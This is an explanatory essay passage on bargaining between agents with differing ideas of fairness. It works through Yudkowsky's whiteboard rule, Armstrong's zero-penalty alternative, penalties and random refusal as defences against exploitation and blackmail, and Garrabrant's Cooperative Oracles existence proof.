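Agents can do worse when both claim too much. The 2017 post *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalises Yudkowsky's idea, gives an example in which two players each choose a probability of cooperating. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so both get 1 if they always cooperate. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always does, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each will let the other have at most 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff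 falls short of 1.1. The best deal that satisfies both gives each a payoff *x*, where *x* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *x*), or about 0.77. This is less than the 0.8 each was initially willing to let the other have, and less than the 1 each would get if both always cooperated.

### When it pays to give in

If agent 2 is certain to claim (10.5, 13), agent 1 gets 10.5 by agreeing and only 10 by using its list. But Yudkowsky claims that looser standards lower an agent's expected payoff against partners that might exploit them.

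Suppose half of agent 1's partners sincerely regard (10.5, 13) as fair and use agent 2's list, whatever agent 1 does. The other half are opportunists that read agent 1's program and claim whatever brings them the most. Agent 1's payoffs under three policies are as follows.

| Agent 1's policy | Against sincere partners | Against opportunists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (10.5, 13) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
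| Refuse any deal below 12 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Use the descending list | 10 | 12 | 11 |

Opportunists settle for 12 whether agent 1 uses its list or refuses every deal below 12, because they would get less by claiming more. With sincere partners, the list gets agent 1 two more units than refusal does, so it is better than refusal whenever some partners are sincere. Here the list also does better than giving in, but refusal does not.

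If a share *p* of partners sincerely believe that (10.5, 13) is fair, the list brings agent 1 an average of 10*p* + 12(1 − *p*). This is more than 10.5 only if *p* is below three-quarters, so agent 1 does better to accept (10.5, 13) when *p* is higher.

Yudkowsky similarly concludes that an agent in the Ultimatum Game can't gain by estimating its fair share as higher or lower than others do. This makes the prevailing idea of fairness a kind of *Schelling point*, an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it. So the rule discourages individual agents from exaggerating their claims, but it doesn't correct a lopsided standard that most agents already share. In a population that regards (10.5, 13) as fair, an agent in agent 1's position that insists on (12, 12) does worse than it would by accepting the shared standard.

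It also matters why a partner refuses to compromise. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody should reject a field's harvest because the yield is "unfair", since the field won't produce more in response. A robot whose code rejects every offer below $9 is different if somebody designed it that way, because if agents gave in to such robots, anyone could gain by building one or becoming one. It may be hard to tell from a single encounter whether a stubborn partner is more like the field or the robot.

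### Partners with somewhere else to go

The protection also fails if the other side can make up its loss elsewhere. Yudkowsky warns that a smaller deal must leave the other agent worse off even after counting its costs and other opportunities. In his example, a buyer of paperclips gets a lower price but only half the quantity it wanted, and can then go next door and do the same again.

Suppose a buyer wants 100 boxes of paperclips, each worth $1.50 to it. The seller thinks $1 a box is fair, but the buyer insists on 80 cents. At the seller's price, the buyer would gain 50 cents a box, or $50 in all. If the seller agrees to sell only 50 boxes at 80 cents, the buyer gains 70 cents a box, or $35, so its demand has cost it $15. But if a second seller sells it another 50 boxes on the same terms, the buyer gains $70. Both sellers have followed the rule as they understood it, yet the buyer has profited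 from its demand. To avoid this, each seller would need to know about the other's offer, which it can't learn from the buyer's program alone.

### Why the rule refuses blackmail

Yudkowsky notes that the whiteboard rule also keeps an agent from giving in to blackmail. The two parts of the rule block different demands. Suppose again that each agent can "wreck" a round, which gives both 0 for that round. Agent 2 threatens to wreck all four rounds unless agent 1 agrees to (3, 18). An agent that considered only the immediate choice would take 3 rather than 0. Under the first part of the rule, agent 1 refuses, because it would get less than 12 while agent 2 got more.

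A blackmailer that knew about the first part could make a more modest demand, such as (3, 11). Both agents would do worse than at (12, 12), so the first part would permit it. The second part rules out this demand, because agent 1 would get less than the 8 it gets from mutual defection while agent 2 would get more.

If agent 2 wrecks the game anyway, both get 0. The rule allows that outcome, since both do worse than 8, so agent 1 is still exposed to a partner that carries out threats no matter how much it loses. The rule does protect agent 1 from partners that would make the threat only if they gained from it, because they can read agent 1's code and see that the threat would get them 0 and proposing (12, 12) would get them 12.

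The rule's baseline is "the Nash equilibrium", but the game has more than one once wrecking is possible. Mutual wrecking is also an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner wrecks gets 0 whatever it does. If agent 1 used (0, 0) as its baseline instead of (8, 8), it could accept (3, 11) under the rule. The baseline has to be one that the blackmailer's threat can't lower, and the whiteboard definition doesn't include a way to choose it when a game has several equilibria.

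Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* argues that refusing blackmail and sometimes refusing low offers in the Ultimatum Game are both rational under logical decision theory. The theory tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does wherever someone runs or predicts it. On this account, a reputation for refusing such deals can be seen as a reputation for following one systematic theory, rather than as the useful kind of irrationality people often call it. The argument fits agents whose partners can read their programs, because how an agent would respond to a threat can then affect whether anyone makes it.

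### The fair outcome that the rule takes for granted

The whiteboard rule doesn't define what is fair. Yudkowsky calls the definition of *N* "magical" because utilities have no common scale for dividing them evenly. When a reader raised this problem, Yudkowsky replied that he was asking how to implement a fair outcome once it was known. He hoped a good answer might later help show what *N* should be.

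The rule works without a common scale because it compares each agent's payoff in a deal only with that same agent's payoff at *N*. Changing either agent's scale therefore doesn't affect which deals the rule allows. The descending lists also keep their meaning, as long as we convert their entries in the same way.

The two agents don't have to agree on *N* either, and the proposal is most useful when they don't. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists it among the approaches that might limit the damage when advanced AI systems commit to incompatible demands. But the lists don't recover much unless the agents' ideas of fairness are reasonably close. In the four-round game, a claim of (10.5, 13) still leads to (10, 11), while a claim of (9, 14) leaves agent 1 with nothing to gain from a deal.

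Yudkowsky expects agents to meet somewhere in the middle unless one of them has a completely skewed idea of fairness. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect AI systems' bargaining procedures to be similar enough to make their demands compatible. The incentive against exaggeration doesn't settle this disagreement. It discourages an agent from claiming more than it believes is fair, but two agents can sincerely disagree about what is fair and so make incompatible demands.

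## How large should the penalty for an unfair demand be?

If agent 1 starts from (12, 12) and agent 2 from (10.5, 13), their descending lists meet at (10, 11). The *fairness penalty* is how much an agent's payoff falls, against a firm partner, for each unit it demands beyond what that partner thinks fair. It is 1 here, because agent 2 demands 13 when agent 1 thinks 12 is fair, and gets 11, one unit less than 12.

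Yudkowsky's principle requires some penalty but doesn't set its size. A larger penalty discourages exaggerated claims more, but destroys more value whenever the partner is sincere.

### Armstrong's rule

In a comment on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed no penalty. Each agent gets what the other thinks is fair for it. If agent 2 thinks agent 1 should get 10.5, and agent 1 thinks agent 2 should get 12, the outcome is (10.5, 12). The agents can produce it with a lottery that has a 40% chance of (12, 12), a 30% chance of (9, 14) and a 30% chance of (10, 10).

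Both agents prefer (10.5, 12) to (10, 11). Armstrong argued that it is the best they can do if neither may get more than the other thinks fair. That condition limits agent 1 to 10.5 and agent 2 to 12, which is what his rule gives them. The outcome is still inside the frontier, since 2 × 10.5 + 3 × 12 = 57 and the same sum is 60 on the frontier.

Under this rule, agent 2's claim affects only agent 1's payoff. If agent 2 claims (9, 14), the outcome is (9, 12), and if it claims (12, 12), the outcome is (12, 12). Agent 2 gets 12 either way, so it can't gain by exaggerating. Agent 1 also keeps more when the two disagree sharply. Against a claim of (9, 14) it gets 9, while the descending lists left it with 8, the same as no deal.

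The rule is meant for claims that conflict. If each agent offered more than the other asked for, with agent 1 proposing (10.5, 13) and agent 2 proposing (12, 12), the rule would award them (12, 13), which four rounds can't produce. But in that case either agent could accept the other's proposal.

Armstrong also made a different bargaining proposal in 2013, which is easy to confuse with this section's rule. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) describes it in an appendix. The proposal rescales each agent's utility so that disagreement counts as 0 and the agent's best attainable outcome as 1, then picks the outcome with the highest total. In the four-round game, that outcome is (12, 12). Treutlein objects that maximising this total doesn't guarantee every participant a gain. The proposal selects a point on the frontier for agents that all accept the same method,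 whereas this section's rule is for agents that disagree about what is fair.

According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always be on the frontier and also give agents no incentive to lie about their utility functions. This gave Armstrong a reason to consider outcomes inside the frontier. Yudkowsky responded with his own scheme, which he wanted to stay as close to the frontier as possible while keeping the incentives stable. By that standard, a penalty of zero looks ideal, provided the incentives are stable.

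### Partners that lose nothing by harming you

One commenter on the 2013 post argued that a penalty is too small if it only makes an unfair claim no better than a fair one. Agent 2 gets 12 whether it claims (12, 12) or (8, 14⅔), but the second claim leaves agent 1 with only 8. The usual definition of rationality doesn't determine which of two equally good options an agent will pick, and the commenter thought it sensible to assume that the other agent will pick the one that hurts you more.

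The commenter imagined agents that always choose what is best for themselves and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other agent. The commenter called them "pirates", after a puzzle about pirates dividing gold. Under Armstrong's rule, a pirate in agent 2's position claims (8, 14⅔), which leaves agent 1 with no gain. Even a tiny penalty prevents this. At 0.01 per unit, the extreme claim would bring the pirate about 11.97 instead of 12, so it claims (12, 12).

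The penalty must be larger for an agent that enjoys harming others. Suppose agent 2 would give up 0.02 units of its own payoff to take one unit from agent 1. Along the frontier, each unit that agent 2 adds to its claim takes 1.5 units from agent 1, which is worth 0.03 to agent 2. The penalty therefore has to be more than 0.03.

Agents this spiteful may be rare, but small errors can have the same effect. If agent 1 slightly misjudges agent 2's payoffs, a skewed claim that should have made no difference to agent 2 might bring it 12.01. Agent 2 would then have a reason to skew its claim even if it weren't spiteful.

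If an agent loses nothing by making a harmful claim, it can also easily use that claim as a threat. Agent 2 could say that it will claim (8, 14⅔) unless agent 1 agrees that agent 2's fair share is 12.5. Under Armstrong's rule, agent 2 would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, but with a penalty of 1 it would lose 2⅔. Armstrong noted in his original comment that agents could still negotiate over changing their ideas of fairness, which left room for blackmail. When another reader pressed the point, someone in the thread conceded it but argued that every system has this weakness. Even if a lottery picks one agent to decide everything, each agent can promise to be a kinder or harsher dictator depending on what the other promises. That is true, but systems differ in how much an agent loses by keeping the harsher promise.

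The commenter who introduced the pirates admitted that a penalty is itself a kind of blackmail, a threat of loss unless partners moderate their claims. The commenter was willing to give in to it because there is nothing to lose by complying with such a small demand.

### Partners that give way

Yudkowsky had a different reason for wanting a penalty. He imagined a population of agents that bargain in pairs. Both agents state at the same time which deals they would accept, and the outcome is the best deal acceptable to both. Most agents regard some point N as fair and accept less only if their partner also does worse. A few will accept another point, N′, that favours their partner. If agents lose nothing by claiming N′ against the majority, even one exploitable agent gives everyone else a reason to claim it.

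Suppose agent 2 faces ten partners in turn. Nine follow Armstrong's rule with (12, 12) as their fair point, and the tenth accepts any claim. If agent 2 claims 12, it gets 12 from each. If it claims 13, it gets 13 from the tenth partner and still gets 12 from the others, for an average of 12.1.

Agents in the other position can reason the same way. When two such agents meet, one claims (10.5, 13) and the other (13, 10.5), and Armstrong's rule gives them 10.5 each. Claiming more gained each agent 0.1 on average while the others were moderate, but each loses 1.5 when both members of a pair do it. Neither can recover the loss by going back to a claim of 12, because under this rule an agent's own claim doesn't affect what a firm partner lets it have. The agents have escaped one Prisoner's Dilemma but created a second, in which the same reasoning favours ever larger claims until two firm agents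 end up with 8 each.

A simple linear model shows how large the penalty must be to prevent this. Suppose a share *q* of partners give way to any demand, and the rest impose a penalty of *s* for each unit demanded beyond the fair amount. An agent that demands *x* extra units gains *x* from a partner that gives way and loses *sx* against a firm one. Its average gain is

*qx* − (1 − *q*)*sx*.

This is negative when

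*s* > *q*/(1 − *q*).

If one partner in ten gives way, the penalty *s* must be more than 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. If *s* were exactly 1/9 and agent 2 claimed 13, it would get 13 from one partner and 11 8/9 from each of the other nine. Its average would be 12, the same as it gets by claiming 12. If half the partners give way, *s* must be more than 1.

The model assumes that agent 2 makes the same claim to everyone, but agents that can read each other's programs can make different claims to different partners. One commenter thought that any agent that changes its definition of fairness to suit its partner must be exploitable, but another pointed out an exception, an agent that raises its claim against partners that give way and returns to its usual claim when the larger one would hurt it. Penalties from firm agents can't discourage this, because the agent never makes the larger claim to them. Against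 such an agent, firm agents need only a penalty large enough to break the tie that the pirates exploited. The larger penalty matters when agents have to settle on an idea of fairness before they know whom they will meet.

The model also assumes that partners adjust their claims in response to the penalty. DiGiovanni doubts that partners do this if they commit to a demand without looking at the other side's policy.

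### Why agents might choose small penalties anyway

The commenter who replaced Yudkowsky's lists with functions noticed that agents have a reason to reduce their own penalties. Drawn as a curve, agent 1's function falls by half a unit for each unit that agent 1 loses, and agent 2's has a slope of a quarter, measured the same way. The two curves cross at (10, 11).

If agent 1 reduces its slope to a tenth while agent 2's curve stays the same, the crossing point moves to about (10.2, 11.8). Both agents do better, and agent 1 gains because agent 2 concedes more when it loses less. Agent 2 has the same reason to flatten its own curve. If each agent chooses its best curve while treating the other's as fixed, both keep flattening until each gets almost exactly what the other thinks fair, which is Armstrong's result.

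The table below combines these curves with the linear model. The last column shows the share of partners that would have to give in before an agent gained by exaggerating its claims.

| Slopes of the two curves | Deal | Penalty on agent 2 per unit | Share giving way at which overclaiming breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ¼ | (10, 11) | 1 | 50% |
| 1/10 and 1/10 | (10.38, 11.84) | 0.16 | 14% |
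| 1/100 and 1/100 | (10.49, 11.98) | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 0 and 0 | (10.5, 12) | 0 | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first reduction. With slopes of a tenth, both agents are close to Armstrong's outcome, and an agent still doesn't benefit from overclaiming unless about one partner in seven concedes. Flattening the curves further gains agent 1 at most 0.12 and agent 2 at most 0.16, and removes nearly all the remaining protection against overclaiming.

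The commenter who introduced the pirates expected penalties to approach zero among sufficiently intelligent agents that could read each other's decision procedures perfectly, and called punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation. Another commenter considered a zero penalty optimal for an agent that reliably refuses blackmail. But the population argument depends on whether other agents give in to unfair demands, and an agent's own firmness doesn't change that. A penalty close to zero is reasonable only if hardly any other agents give in.

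### Refusing at random

An agent can also penalise an unfair demand without proposing a compromise. It can accept the demand with some probability and otherwise refuse, leaving both sides at the disagreement point. Another commenter on the 2013 post suggested this, with an acceptance probability that falls as the demand rises.

Let *F* be the payoff that an agent considers fair for its partner, *O* the payoff that the partner demands, and *d* the partner's payoff if there is no deal. If the agent accepts with probability *p*, the partner expects *pO* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Setting this equal to *F* gives

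*p* = (*F* − *d*)/(*O* − *d*).

When agent 2 demands (10.5, 13), agent 1 accepts with probability (12 − 8)/(13 − 8) = 0.8. Agent 2's expected utility is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, and agent 1's is 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 10. Like the descending lists, the formula works on any utility scale.

Armstrong's rule improves on this result by raising agent 1's expected payoff from 10 to 10.5 while keeping agent 2's at 12. If agent 1 makes the demand, agent 2 is the one who benefits from the rule. To hold agent 1 to 10.5 by refusing some of the time, agent 2 would accept (12, 12) with probability 0.625, and both would expect 10.5. Under Armstrong's rule, agent 2 would again expect 12. Agent 2 does worse by refusing because a refusal eliminates both agents' gains from the deal.

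Random refusal is more useful when the partner won't consider a compromise. Armstrong's rule works only if agent 2 will accept 12 after asking for 13. If agent 2's program accepts only (10.5, 13), agent 1 can only accept or refuse. Agent 1 gets just 8 if it always refuses, but always accepting would reward the demand. If it refuses one time in five, it gets 10 on average and agent 2 gains nothing by making the demand.

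One reader still considered this exploitable, because agent 2 gets its full 12 while agent 1 gets less than 12. The commenter replied that agent 2 gains nothing by making the demand, and that agent 1 can always accept slightly less often. If one partner in ten gives in to the demand, agent 1 must lower *p* from 0.8 to just under 0.78 to keep agent 2 from gaining by it. This reduces agent 1's payoff by only about 0.06 on average each time it faces the demand.

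### Random refusal in the Ultimatum Game

The idea reappears in *planecrash*, a work of fiction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, where children learn how to divide 12 sweets. If one child proposes to keep 7 instead of an equal share of 6, the other should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, so that the proposer gets slightly less than 6 on average. If the proposer asks for 8, the probability should be below 6/8, by a somewhat larger margin. These fractions come from the formula above with *d* = 0, and the margins create the penalty. *How to Give in to Threats* (Samin, 2024) uses the passage as the model for a general response to threats and ultimatums.

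Yudkowsky had earlier given a version with an explicit penalty for the $10 Ultimatum Game, in which the responder considers $5 fair. The responder accepts an offer of *q* dollars below $5 with probability

*p* = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01,

where *q* is now the offer rather than the share of partners that give way. Without the exponent, every low offer would bring the proposer exactly $5 on average. With it, an offer of $4 succeeds about 83% of the time, and the proposer expects about $4.99.

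A penalty this small provides little protection. If one responder in a hundred accepts everything, a proposer that offers $4 gets $6 from that responder and an average of $4.99 from each of the others, so it averages slightly more than the $5 it would get from an even split. Raising the exponent to 1.17 would discourage every low offer even if one responder in ten accepted everything. The other responders would then accept $4 about 81% of the time instead of 83%, and $1 about 50% of the time instead of 55%. The much better protection is worth these slightly lower acceptance rates, at least in a game this simple.

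Experiments in which people split $10 show a different pattern. In results that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers, so a proposer could expect to earn $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15 respectively. Lowering the offer from $5 to $4 therefore cost the proposer an average of 6 cents, and lowering it to $3 cost another $1.59. Among participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, 92% accepted $4, so a proposer could expect to earn more from this mildly unfair offer ($5.52) than from an equal split ($4.95).

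Yudkowsky suggests that the harsh response to $3 offers may make sense if some people, whom he calls "doves", usually accept them. Suppose ordinary responders accept $3 with probability 70% and doves with probability 90%. The proposer expects $4.90 from an ordinary responder and $6.30 from a dove. On average, offering $3 earns more than the $5 from an equal split if more than one responder in 14 is a dove. If ordinary responders instead accept 45% of the time, as in the experiments, more than half of responders would have to be doves for the $3 offer to earn more. These figures fit Yudkowsky's argument about the population, but they don't show that people refuse low offers because of doves.

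A responder can refuse often and still do little to deter unfair offers. A reader of Samin's post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, such as 40% for $4 out of $10. That rule makes $5 the proposer's best offer, as intended. But the responder refuses even an equal split half the time, and offering $4 instead lowers the proposer's expected payoff only from $2.50 to $2.40. Samin replied that Yudkowsky's version is better because the responder accepts as often as possible without becoming exploitable.

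### What the partner gets after a refusal

The acceptance probability depends heavily on *d*, the partner's payoff if there is no deal. Samin applies the rule to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. A coin toss to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2, which Samin takes as fair. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the formula gives a probability of (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), so Samin's driver swerves about 97% of the time. A crash is so bad that a 3% risk of one is enough to remove the gain from committing.

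If the other driver would lose only 10 in a crash, swerving 97% of the time would give that driver about 4.6 on average, well above the fair 2. The right probability of swerving would be 80%. An agent that overestimates how much its partner would lose from disagreement will therefore give way too often. An agent that reads its partner's program may learn what the partner will do without learning how much the partner would lose.

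The partner's other opportunities also count towards *d*. Suppose agent 2 can make a deal worth 11 to it with somebody else if agent 1 refuses. If agent 1 still accepts (10.5, 13) with probability 0.8, agent 2 expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 11 = 12.6, which is more than the 12 it would get from the fair division. To remove this gain, agent 1 would have to lower the probability to (12 − 11)/(13 − 11) = 0.5, which reduces its own average payoff to 9.25. If agent 2 can get more than 12 elsewhere, agent 1 can't bring agent 2's expected payoff down to 12 even by always refusing. Agent 1 should then probably reconsider whether (12, 12) is a fair division, since agent 2 would do better by dealing with somebody else.

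A second offer from the same partner has a similar effect. One reply to Samin's post works through a case in which a responder in the $10 game refuses an offer of $1 and the proposer then offers $5. If the responder accepts the first offer about half the time and always accepts the second, the proposer averages about $7 and the responder $3. The responder treated *d* as 0, but a refusal leaves the proposer with $5. With *d* = 5, the formula gives an acceptance probability of (5 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0 for the first offer.

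The advice in that reply is effectively the same. An agent should always refuse the opening offer of a partner that will improve it later, and refuse at random only once the partner has made its final offer. This works if the agent can tell which offer is final. Another commenter pointed out that a partner may honestly refuse to improve its offer, try its alternative, find it worse than expected, and come back. Refusing to reopen talks would then lose a deal that both sides want. But if the agent is known to reopen talks, partners can start with a low offer and return with a better one whenever the first is refused. The commenter saw no way to accommodate honest partners without encouraging this tactic.

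## Does an outcome acceptable to every agent always exist?

Two agents that insist on their own standards of fairness still need a deal that meets both. With the descending lists they may not find one, because two short lists can have no entry in common. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant wrote *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of posts about joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. The series formalizes Yudkowsky's rule and gives a condition under which a mutually acceptable outcome must exist for any number of agents.

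In this framework, each player chooses a strategy, which assigns a probability to each of its actions, and an outcome is a list of strategies, one per player. Each player also has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. Garrabrant calls this the player's "fair set" but warns that the word "fair" is a little weird. A player may find it fair to exploit others, so "acceptable set" is closer to the meaning.

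The procedure takes the outcomes in every player's acceptable set and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them, meaning that no other mutually acceptable outcome is better for one player and worse for none. If several qualify, it picks one arbitrarily. The result can be inside the Pareto frontier of the whole game, because the outcomes that would improve on it may be missing from some player's set.

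Garrabrant's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, their expected payoffs are

*U*₁ = 2*q* − *p* and *U*₂ = 2*p* − *q*.

Both players get 1 if they always cooperate and 0 if they always defect. Suppose each player feels exploited whenever the other gets more. Player 1 then accepts an outcome if player 2's payoff, 2*p* − *q*, is no more than its own, 2*q* − *p*. This simplifies to *p* ≤ *q*, so player 1 won't cooperate more often than player 2 does. Player 2 accepts an outcome if *q* ≤ *p*. Both conditions hold only when *p* = *q*, and each player then gets *p*, so the procedure picks full cooperation, *p* = *q* = 1, which is on the frontier.

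### What a player may refuse

Some standards can't be met together. If both players insisted on a payoff of at least 1.1, no outcome would satisfy both, since their payoffs add up to *p* + *q*, which is at most 2. The theorem therefore has to restrict the acceptable sets.

For each player *i*, there must be a rule *f*ᵢ that assigns a set of that player's own strategies to every outcome *r*. The assigned set must never be empty, and it must be convex, which means that it contains every mixture of any two strategies in it. The rule must also have a closed graph: if some outcomes approach *r*, and strategies drawn from their assigned sets approach a strategy *s*, then *s* must belong to the set assigned to *r*. A rule with these properties is a *Kakutani map*. The acceptable set consists of the outcomes at which the player's own strategy *r*ᵢ is among those that the rule assigns:

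*F*ᵢ = { *r* : *r*ᵢ ∈ *f*ᵢ(*r*) }.

We can think of *f*ᵢ as the correction player *i* would make to its own strategy. An outcome is acceptable to the player if it can leave its strategy as it is. If player 1 won't cooperate more than its partner, its correction is *f*₁(*p*, *q*) = min(*p*, *q*). The player lowers *p* to *q* if *p* is higher, and otherwise changes nothing.

A player must have at least one acceptable response to anything the others might do, so it can refuse an outcome only if it could have acted differently. Player 1 can't insist on a payoff of 1.1, because player 2 can always defect, and player 1 then gets at most 0. A player with no choices must accept every outcome. The requirement is mild in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player that objects to being exploited can defect.

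The acceptable responses also mustn't jump as the others' strategies change. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate. Suppose player 1 insists on always cooperating if *q* is at least ½ and always defecting if *q* is lower, while player 2 insists on *q* = 1 − *p*. No outcome satisfies both players. If player 1 always cooperates, player 2 must always defect, but then player 1 must defect too. If player 1 always defects, player 2 must always cooperate, but then player 1 must cooperate too. If player 1 instead accepts every value of *p* when *q* is exactly ½, then (½, ½) satisfies both players.

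The descending lists from the four-round game meet the condition once we replace them with continuous functions. Let *p* and *q* now be the average shares of rounds in which agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Agent 1's list becomes *p* ≤ (1 + 7*q*)/8, and agent 2's becomes *q* ≤ (1.25 + 11*p*)/14. Each agent has an acceptable response to anything the other does. The two limits meet at *p* = 0.65 and *q* = 0.6, which again gives payoffs of (10, 11).

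### Why the acceptable sets must meet

The proof relies on a theorem that Kakutani proved in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (1941). Brouwer's older theorem is that every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself leaves at least one point where it is. In one dimension, the function's graph is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must cross the diagonal, where output equals input.

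Kakutani extended the result to rules that send each point to a set of points. If the sets are non-empty, closed and convex and the rule has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own set. To prove this, he divides the region into ever smaller pieces. For each division, he chooses one point from the set at each corner and fills in the values between corners to make a continuous function. Each function has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. As the pieces shrink, a subsequence of these fixed points converges to a point that belongs to its own set.

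Garrabrant's proof then takes three steps.

1. Combine the players' corrections into one rule that assigns to each outcome *r* every list of strategies with one entry from each *f*ᵢ(*r*). The combined rule inherits the properties that Kakutani's theorem needs.
2. By that theorem, some outcome *r* belongs to the set that the combined rule assigns to it. Every player's strategy in *r* is then one that its own correction allows, so *r* is acceptable to all of them. The set *F* of all such outcomes is also closed and bounded, so a continuous payoff function has a highest value on it.
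3. Find the outcomes in *F* that give player 1 the most. Among those, keep the ones that give player 2 the most, and continue through all *n* players. Any outcome that remains is Pareto optimal in *F*. If another acceptable outcome were worse for nobody and better for somebody, take the first player in the order who gains. Everyone earlier in the order gets the same as before, so the other outcome was still available when that player's turn came, and the procedure would have kept it instead.

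The last step uses an order that favours player 1, but only to show that an optimum exists. The procedure may pick a different optimum.

For two players, much of this is older than Garrabrant's posts. Kakutani used his theorem to simplify the proof of von Neumann's result about two closed sets of strategy pairs. If one set contains a non-empty, convex range of responses by player 1 to each strategy of player 2, and the other does the same with the roles exchanged, the sets have a point in common. All the acceptable sets in Garrabrant's examples have this form. His contribution is to treat the sets as standards of fairness and choose the best outcome that satisfies them.

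The theorem guarantees that an acceptable outcome exists, but not that it is any better than having no agreement. For example, a player's standard could be to accept an outcome if their strategy is a best reply to the others'. This standard satisfies the theorem's condition in any finite game. If all players use it, the mutually acceptable outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria, and the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

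### Two players who each claim 1.1

Garrabrant's second example is the one in which each player claims 1.1, allows the other at most 0.8, and deducts 0.1 from that limit for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of its claim. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome if

0.8 − *U*₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − *U*₁).

Substituting the payoffs gives 0.8 − 2*p* + *q* ≥ 0.11 − 0.2*q* + 0.1*p*. Collecting terms gives 2.1*p* ≤ 0.69 + 1.2*q*, or

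*p* ≤ (40*q* + 23)/70.

Player 2's condition is the same with *p* and *q* exchanged. The outcomes that satisfy both conditions form a kite with corners at (0, 0), (23/70, 0), (23/30, 23/30) and (0, 23/70). Both players do better at (23/30, 23/30) than at any other point of the kite. At that corner *p* = *q*, so 70*p* = 40*p* + 23, which gives each player 23/30, or about 0.77.

Both would get 1 if they always cooperated, but each rejects that outcome because it gives the other more than 0.8. Without the deduction that discourages exaggeration, each would hold the other to 0.8, as Armstrong's rule does, and both would get 0.8. Each therefore loses about 0.23, of which 0.2 comes from the conflict between their claims and only about 0.03 from the deduction.

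A larger deduction leaves both players with less. If each player deducts *s* per unit instead of 0.1, both get (0.8 − 1.1*s*)/(1 − *s*), which is 0.5 when *s* is 0.5 and 0 when *s* is 8/11. If *s* is above 8/11, player 1 would reject even mutual defection as too generous to player 2. Player 1 would then have no acceptable response to a player that always defects, so its set would no longer meet the condition, and the two players' sets wouldn't overlap. *Cooperative Oracles* notes that other numbers might make the example invalid for this kind of reason.

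Garrabrant's numbers also don't fully protect player 1. If player 2 always defects, player 1's condition still allows player 1 to cooperate with any probability up to 23/70. At that limit, player 1 gets about −0.33 and player 2 about 0.66, although player 1 could have secured 0 by defecting. The second part of Yudkowsky's whiteboard rule forbids this, since player 1 does worse than at the Nash equilibrium while player 2 does better. Adding the requirement *p* ≤ 2*q* would prevent player 1's payoff from falling below 0. The new set still satisfies Kakutani's condition, and two such players still end up at 23/30.

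### Losing value without disagreeing

Players can also end up inside the frontier when they agree completely about fairness. An outcome in this framework is a list of separate strategies, so the players can't toss a shared coin unless the game provides one.

In Kalai and colleagues' game of fighting or giving way, suppose again that each player feels exploited whenever the other gets more. This standard meets the condition, because a player can always fight. Both players accept an outcome only if they fight with the same probability, and the best such outcome gives each of them 3⅛. A shared coin toss would give each 5, so they each lose 1⅞ because they can't coordinate their randomness, even though neither has claimed more than an equal share.

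### A partner that accepts anything

The third example pairs the player that won't cooperate more than its partner with one that always cooperates and regards any outcome in which it cooperates as fair. Player 2 therefore accepts only outcomes with *q* = 1, and player 1 accepts all of these, whatever the value of *p*. The payoffs are 2 − *p* for player 1 and 2*p* − 1 for player 2, ranging from (2, −1), where player 1 always defects, to (1, 1), where both always cooperate.

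Raising *p* helps player 2 and hurts player 1, so all these outcomes are Pareto optimal among the acceptable ones. They are also all on the frontier of the whole game, so efficiency can't be used to choose among them. The procedure may pick any of them, including the one in which player 2 gets −1, because the framework protects a player only to the extent that the player's own set does.

One commenter suggested repeating the procedure on the remaining outcomes until nothing changes. The reply was that the proof requires that players can rule out outcomes through their own actions. Once only the Pareto-optimal outcomes remain, a player can't always move from one to another by changing only its own strategy, so the proof no longer applies.

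### Choosing between consistent predictions

The condition on acceptable sets came from work on *reflective oracles*. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced these imaginary devices, which answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. An ordinary device would run into contradictions, since a program could ask what it was about to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids them by answering some questions at random. If a program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, for example, the oracle may give either answer when asked whether the probability is above ½. Players can use the oracle to predict each other without an endless chain of simulations, and if each chooses its best reply, they play a Nash equilibrium.

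More than one set of oracle answers can be consistent. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. An oracle would be right if it predicted mutual defection, mutual cooperation, or any equal probability of cooperation in between. A *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle selected for good outcomes from among the consistent ones, so its answers still correctly describe what each program does.

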